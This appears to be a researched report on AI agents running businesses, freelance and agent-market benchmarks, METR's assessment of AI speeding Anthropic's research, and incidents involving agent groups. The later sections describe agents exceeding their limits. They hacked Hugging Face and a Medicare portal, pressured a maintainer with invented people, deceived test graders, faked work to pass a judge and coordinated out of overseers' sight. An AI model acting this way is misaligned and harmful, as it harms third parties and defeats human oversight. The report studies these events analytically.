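Skyfall AI, a start-up in Toronto and San Francisco, announced in July 2026 that it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million and put an AI chief executive in charge, aiming to double revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) adds that any employees of the business, probably five at most, would receive a departure package.

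Skyfall later bought three businesses. On 9 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one of them had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, beating the original target before the deadline. Another's monthly revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase.

The gain is promising but hard to interpret. A small online business can double its revenue for many reasons, including heavier advertising, and may do so without making more profit. The best result among three businesses will also look better than the typical one. Their profits over a full year, compared with those of similar businesses run by human owners, would be better evidence.

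Skyfall AI claims more in its publicity than in its own description of the product. It says in its press release that the system, called Steve, runs the businesses autonomously and is the world's first AI chief executive. PYMNTS points out that the Chinese company NetDragon Websoft had already given an AI system the title of rotating chief executive. Such a title reveals very little about who makes the decisions. Skyfall AI says in the same release that a human owner still sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions, which gives people a larger role than the legal duties in the July plan.

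### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can complete a paid job to a professional standard. This is a narrower test than running a shop, which mixes many skills and may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, together worth $144,000, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success if a client would accept it as at least as good.

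When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher scores.

| Agent | Success rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

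Allowing for chance in a sample of 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%, still well above 2.5%. Part of the gain came from a better set-up, in which one agent revised its work after a second agent criticised it. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, versus $50 for the other new models, because its tokens cost more. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, while the average fee was $600. Most attempts probably cost less, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the good results among the failures.

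Checking agents' work is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in design software, which AI systems still do badly. The judge's error rate is one of the few direct measurements relevant to Catalini and his co-authors' prediction that checking will stay expensive.

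Agents in the index did not fail more often on projects that took people longer, which also conflicts with an assumption behind METR's time horizon. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and they finished some long ones in minutes. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to which freelancers will face competition first.

A high score would still not mean that agents could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained. Freelancers also have to find clients, work out what they want and agree on a price, but someone has already done this for the tasks in the index.

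### Markets made up of agents

If agents ran many firms, they would mostly trade with other agents. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a simulated market for studying this. In its main experiments, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented competing businesses such as restaurants. When the search system showed them the right options, the best models came close to the best possible deals for customers, but their results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product. Firms in such a market would have much more reason to spend money on replying faster than on improving what they sold. However, the models tested are now old, and a person could tell an agent to collect several offers before choosing.

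The marketplace assigned its agents the roles of buyer and seller. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would start dealing with one another without being told to. They built 24 small worlds that each lasted 25 days and had six identical agents, based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent began with 38 units of energy, used three units a day to stay active and a little more each time it called the model, and shut down permanently if it ran out. The only way to create energy was to solve one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day, worth 14, 22 or 34 units. The agents could send messages, vote for a leader and give each other energy.

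In a separate trial with no puzzles to solve, the agents talked and held elections but never gave each other anything. When there was paid work, they made gifts and loans. They made 86 transfers in the 12 worlds of the main comparison, and 30 of these kept another agent from shutting down that day. In two of those worlds, no agent transferred anything.

Zhang and Shang also tested whether political power mattered. In half of those 12 worlds the elected leader decided who got each day's puzzles, and in the other half the leader had only a title and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Real power increased inequality among the agents by 0.085, on a scale from 0 for complete equality to 1 for one agent having nearly everything. Leaders gave themselves more of the work, but fewer days passed with the work unassigned, and the longest spells without work were shorter. In one world an agent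 promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

In four more worlds, running out of energy had no effect. The agents made only one gift, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered, but they still competed for office and traded promises of work. This suggests that agents may compete for control of something scarce even when their survival does not depend on it, which matters for the arguments about losing power. However, language models learn from a lot of human writing about elections and favours, so the agents may have been imitating people instead of working out what would benefit them.

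These economies also did not support themselves. In the main comparison, the agents produced 944 units of energy, while their daily charges and model calls used about 3,800. They relied mostly on what they started with, and the average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. The experiment tested the effect of the leader's power in only 12 worlds, and six agents are far too few to represent a market. It is good evidence that agents can form economic relationships without instructions, but not that those relationships can sustain a working economy.

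### Which parts of running a company agents have managed

Founding and running a company involves several steps, and success at one of them says little about the others.

| Step | What agents have done | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding demand | Sold merchandise at a profit to office staff | Suggested many of the products |
| Raising money | Nothing in these trials | Supplied all the starting money |
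| Contracting | Ordered stock and commissioned a mural | Signed the shop lease and stopped an illegal contract |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose staff | Acted as legal employer and carried out the one dismissal |
| Answering for losses | Nothing | Bore all of them |

Finding demand is the least certain entry. Anthropic's staff told Claudius what they wanted, while Luna had to guess what passers-by would buy and was mostly wrong. Skyfall's businesses already had customers when the AI took over. No agent in these trials has found a profitable market among strangers and built a business on it, as Suleyman's test requires.

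Even when agents staff a whole company, a person usually starts it. The journalist Evan Ratliff filled a start-up called HurumoAI with AI agents, but he launched and named the company himself (Gülen, 2025, *A reporter let AI agents run a fake company and chaos followed*).

Investors want to know who will answer for their money, so raising it depends on having someone who can bear losses. Three years' rent on the San Francisco shop is $270,000, nearly three times the sum Luna received. If Luna spends everything, Andon Labs will still owe the landlord. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an agent could own a firm, but ownership alone would not solve this problem. An agent with no property of its own has nothing to lose, so a lender or landlord would still want a person or an established company to guarantee the debt.

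## Measurements inside AI companies

Agents that run shops provide little evidence about whether AI can design better AI. The most detailed outside study of how much AI already helps with that work is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI.

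### How METR studied Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies give it free use of their models.

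Mowshowitz reproduces METR's description of the data on thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers saw:

- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models
- records of training compute and of improvements in algorithms and data use
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code that employees produced and the company's spending on agents
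- surveys in which each team estimated how much AI helped it
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. METR worked mostly with two employees whom it considered Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject, so it had expert help but depended on the company for most of its information.

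METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state whether they relied on the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their research.

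Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The researchers disagreed, and the published conclusion is the view of most of them.

### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's gains would have taken about two years. METR also draws on the redacted evidence for its overall estimate that the current pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

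METR's result depends partly on three models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure is higher because it includes these models. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's models made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at their old pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

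The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scores rose quickly but, according to Rodriguez, objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If five of those points came from the bigger run, the underlying pace was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's objection is compatible with METR's view that training compute has not grown faster than before, because steady growth in spending can still produce an unusually large run in one year.

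| Method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Ord's allowance for the bigger training run | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method, so the range across methods is wider. According to Rodriguez, almost every version of the analysis still gave a figure close to 2.

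Comparing Anthropic with other developers gives a lower figure. METR suggests that Anthropic may have started slowly and then caught up, or that it may have trained its models less specifically for the tests than its rivals did. In the example above, if the industry's scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's 19 points would be 1.9 times its own earlier pace but only 1.4 times the industry's. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison using public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's conclusion but ended up convinced by it.

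Ramez Naam has criticized METR's time-horizon chart, arguing that tests built on easily scored tasks increasingly overstate AI's ability in real research. His criticism applies here too, because all these figures rely on such tasks. Nobody has measured how much of a gain in test scores carries over to real research, but if that share had fallen from 80% to 60%, scores rising 1.9 times as fast would mean real ability was rising about 1.4 times as fast.

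The error could also go the other way. METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has recently solved famous mathematical problems. Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt the exact figure, but it does not show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

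### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. A pace of 1.9 times the old level is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, and the other causes alone to about 1.2 times. Some researchers already used AI before October 2025, so the 1.7 figure measures only the effect of the extra help since then.

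The estimate of AI's contribution depends heavily on the inputs. If the total acceleration is a factor of 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3. If the total is 1.9 and AI causes half of the increase, its contribution is 1.45. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

METR is much more confident about what did not cause the increase. It found that training compute had not started to grow faster. A burst of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of these would explain why it has lasted. Employees also said AI had greatly sped up their work. One told METR that people now found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

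The timing fits too, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, the acceleration's start date is weak evidence that AI caused it. The fact that the acceleration has continued as AI has taken on more of the research is better evidence.

### Why a 12-fold productivity gain is not 12-fold progress

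In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

An employee estimating how much AI helps may also be thinking of only part of the job. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that part 12 times as fast, she finishes her whole job only 1.8 times as fast. The other half would then take more than nine-tenths of her time. Even without this problem, people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's (2025) trial did.

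Even a true 12-fold gain in labour would not make the company's progress 12 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Under the earlier formulas for labour and compute, with compute for experiments held fixed, 12 times the labour raises research input 3.5-fold if the elasticity is 1 and 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. Bigger training runs also contribute to progress. If they accounted for half of the old pace and kept contributing the same amount, overall progress would become 2.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.4 times in the second. METR's estimate lies within that range, so the polls and the benchmark scores contradict each other less clearly than they seem to.

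Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar conversion, estimating that fourfold faster labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. By that estimate, AI would have to speed up labour roughly fourfold to explain all of METR's 1.7-fold contribution. The paper considered a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time and guessed that the real gain was about 1.55-fold.

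The trend in the polls may be more informative than the numbers. If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, a doubling in their estimates still means a doubling in the benefit. However, few of them now do a whole project without AI, so their estimates of how long a project would take without it may be getting less accurate.

### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic has published several measures of AI's role in its research, and they have become stronger over 2026. According to the LessWrong user wunan, an earlier system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) gave a median self-reported gain of two times and a mean of more than three times among heavy users.

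METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research. METR judged the company's survey too small and its questions too coarse. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR noted that outsiders could not check much of the report because it relied heavily on private evidence such as internal tests.

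Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share is a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up development, because people might have written the same code just as quickly, or the code might not have been needed.

The total amount of code is a more useful measure. Contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies agents at least doubled each researcher's output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

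Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI cut coding time to zero, the researcher could only do twice as many projects, so eight times as much code must include a lot that people would not have written before. In a similar case, a commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's note says their team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

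In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". It estimated that Claude led 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings would affect the index. If Claude took over 26% of the work without using any of people's time, and people did the rest at their old speed, output would rise 1.35-fold. METR's estimate of AI's contribution is higher, which is consistent with Anthropic telling METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant.

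Anthropic also estimated several times how much AI was speeding up its research overall. Under its safety policy, AI "dramatically" accelerates research when it enables two years of progress in one. Reaching that threshold triggers security and monitoring commitments.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement about its own acceleration |
|---|---|
| August, risk report | Less than 2 times |
| September, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
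| By early November, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| Shortly before METR's report, share-offering filing | May "imminently" reach its line |
| Later filing | Has reached its line |

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers for August. The public risk report's "less than 2" was therefore literally true, but METR said the report understated the acceleration. Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, quotes the earlier filing. Rodriguez reports the later one, in which Anthropic based its conclusion on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold, not what it would do in response.

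By METR's central estimates, AI alone has not quite doubled the pace of progress. If AI causes 80% of the increase, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to double the pace. That figure is well inside METR's range, so whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on exactly how it counts AI's contribution.

On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish said Anthropic would release its own analysis of the pace of its research in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy. The analysis could help outsiders most by explaining how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from other causes.

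Anthropic has commercial reasons both to emphasise and to play down these figures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this. A high figure would therefore make the shares more attractive, but it would also strengthen the case for regulation and for the costly precautions in Anthropic's own policy.

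### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

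OpenAI's evidence is mostly about use. Agents worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, these amounts would add up to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower, but the company would be unlikely to use so much valuable computing capacity if it thought the agents were useless.

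These figures do not measure how much the agents achieve. Agents needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed, so their success rate without help was less than 18%, compared with the 35% given earlier. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began keeping records in January 2025. But agent use and the supply of compute grew over the same period, so OpenAI cannot attribute the rise to agents alone.

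In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical" in its safety framework. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on thezvi, that it was the first model with that rating OpenAI had released to the public. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the "High" threshold. The rating describes what a model can do, not how fast OpenAI's research is progressing.

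OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives some indication of that speed. On a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, about two months after the older model's release. But a company can make such gains without AI's help, and OpenAI has not published an estimate like METR's of how much AI contributed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki wants developers to combine stronger oversight with coordinated slowdowns when necessary. His expectation is a forecast, though it is informed by results that outsiders cannot see.

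Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. That is lower than Anthropic's 80%, but Google may count code differently and has much more old software to maintain. Neither percentage measures how much AI research is speeding up at either company.

### Spending on compute and the prospects for further acceleration

Some critics think that spending explains more of Anthropic's progress than METR's conclusion suggests. The sceptics Ball mentions include David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were both writing in a personal capacity. The sceptics objected, among other things, that the public evidence lacks rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

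Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of this spending extends to 2045, and $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. These commitments show that Anthropic expects future progress to depend heavily on compute, though they cannot explain past acceleration.

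METR's finding about training compute only partly contradicts the critics. Compute can cause much of each year's progress without causing the change in pace. For example, if growth in training compute produced half of the old pace and still produces the same amount, the contribution of everything else must have nearly tripled for the total to reach 1.9 times the old pace. Research itself would then have accelerated by more than the headline figure.

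Ball adds that agents also run on chips. Anthropic uses agents to write code, design experiments and produce training data, and AI companies have greatly increased the compute they use for this. A speed-up "due to AI" is therefore also partly due to spending on chips, and it could slow if Anthropic stopped adding compute, even if its models continued to improve. The role of chips does not undermine METR's attribution, since the extra chips would have been far less useful without capable agents.

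METR found no evidence that shortages of compute or data, or limits on better algorithms, would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The conclusion surprised METR, which had expected diminishing returns and dependence on compute to make a large acceleration difficult. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading the assessment.

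### What people still do

People still direct the research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR wrote that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described early "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions might come soon.

OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six stages, from choosing a research direction to reporting results. Agents did more at each stage in August than in January, but they rarely did high-level planning. They had taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do. People still set priorities, judged results and decided whether to continue developing a system or release it.

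People may do less of this work as agents improve, but the decisions people still make could also come to limit progress. To remove that limit, agents would have to be able to make those decisions well, or a company would have to be willing to let them decide without checking their choices.

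## Incidents involving large groups of agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days on a project that nobody at the company had assigned them, and broke into another company's computers while working on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and had tried to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them from 7 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and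 the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 8 July some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents got into Hugging Face by using both login details that users had left exposed online and flaws in the company's software. OpenAI's technical report says they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company also went to the police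 before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What the agents were after

Early reports, such as one in Fortune (2026), said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers. METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

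The agents broke into a company to get around a rule that OpenAI's version of the test did not enforce. They could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

METR's evidence for the motive comes partly from an AI system that classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 of them were mainly seeking access to the grader or information about it, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. Most showed some interest in both. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, however, describes the agents as looking for solutions.

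### Missed warnings

The break-in began on 11 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until nine days later, although it had received warnings long before.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to a message board, but they decide the test can continue |
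| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes the software store, and OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests after fixing the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to its agents' role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from this record that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The alarm on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. By then, agents had gained administrator control over part of those systems. OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the research model and related models, and later paused some other training.

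### Two smaller cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month with far fewer agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

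AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being careful.

Hugging Face detected the attack on it without knowing who was responsible, and AISI, a government body, found the activity in its own tests and reported it. These facts are hard to reconcile with the idea, raised by some commentators according to Out-Law, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models.

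In the Australian case, a single OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public medical spending and was apparently not taking part in a hacking test. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models were trying to look up answers and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

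The delay was much longer than in the other cases. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, the breach happened on 19 June and OpenAI had logged it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Government systems had not detected the intrusion. A single agent can therefore go unnoticed for longer than a group of 700 agents, perhaps because it leaves much less evidence.

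### Division of labour

The Hugging Face agents divided up their work without anyone organising them. One agent with a large budget took over another's notes, split the problem of fooling the grader into three approaches, and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents also set up mailboxes, named owners for shared tools, and began signing messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally impersonated another.

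As a group, the agents could do some things that a single agent could not. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot watch the grading. Agents close to finishing volunteered on the board to leave behind automatic reports for the others, and one of these reports revealed part of the command that started the grader. METR thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone.

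But the agents also wasted a lot of effort. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Others confidently predicted when their systems would restart and were wrong. The group never found a general way to fool the grader in the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The 1,200 agents also failed to correct their false belief about the grader. They were nearly all copies of one model and relied on the same paper, so comparing notes gave them little independent evidence.

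Some agents on the board risked failing their own tasks to produce information that only others could use, which self-interest alone would not explain. This behavior is relevant to Christiano's premise that many copies would act together in a takeover. However, several of these volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. Others hesitated and gave in after their peers pressured them.

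### How the plan spread

About 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face before the morning of 11 July, when one agent found a way to read private files there and another confirmed that it worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active in this period quickly joined in.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Agents also occasionally influenced each other towards restraint. When one asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

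The 90% figure probably overstates how easy the agents were to persuade. METR counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and most of those were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. Copies of one model that receive the same news may also make the same choice independently. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining and 21 cited helping their peers, while nearly all wanted information about the grader for themselves. The board clearly spread the opportunity to attack, but it is less clear that it made agents more willing to attack.

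### Too much activity to follow

METR received about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, a person reading 240,000 tokens a day would need about 27,000 working days, or more than a century. METR's team had six days at OpenAI, so it gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The copies tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. They also made errors that the team took some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that the copies had lied.

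However, OpenAI failed to prevent the attack mostly because of poor judgement and communication, not because of the amount of activity. Its staff had found an earlier message board two weeks before, and the heavy activity helped to expose the agents by crashing the software store. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time. The amount of activity did make the attack very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

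### Were faulty tests to blame?

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The missing safeguards mattered as well. In a test that OpenAI designed after the attack, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they had the instructions and software that customers' agents use. OpenAI describes such experiments as preliminary.

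Faulty tests do not explain why the agents attacked someone when given an impossible task instead of reporting that they were stuck. In AISI's case, a configuration error sometimes led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. Impossible tasks also come up in ordinary work, when clients ask for things that cannot be done or files go missing.

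Training seems to explain part of the behaviour. The first messages in May came from an agent that needed a missing protein file, not from a hacking test. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing of systems had increased over training runs that contributed to the research model, because agents sometimes earned higher scores that way. By this account, faults in training tasks taught the model habits that it later used in the test. Outsiders have not checked this account, because METR's investigation did not cover the causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to examine whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

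### Possibility, frequency and aims

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot. It shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves without instructions and break into a well-defended company, which was only a prediction before July 2026.

The incidents cannot be used to estimate how often agents behave this way. AISI recorded such actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), including nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). The runs were not independent, because most of the actions were part of one agent's continuing effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. All the runs also used the same challenge with safeguards off. Nobody has published the counts needed to calculate a rate for ordinary use.

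These incidents are also weak evidence that agents have lasting aims of their own. Almost everything the Hugging Face agents did was directed at passing a test. METR found many attempts to deceive the automatic grader but only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, although a few gave harmful files innocent descriptions. A reader who commented on the investigator's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that communicating, hiding information and influencing the grader all help a system that is trying very hard to finish its task.

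A group's project can outlast the agents that started it. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the message board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator control.

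## Records of employment and business activity

Most employers use AI for ordinary office work. American payroll records up to mid-2026 show no widespread job losses from AI. They do show fewer young people working in the occupations where AI can do the most, but economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused.

### The gap among young workers
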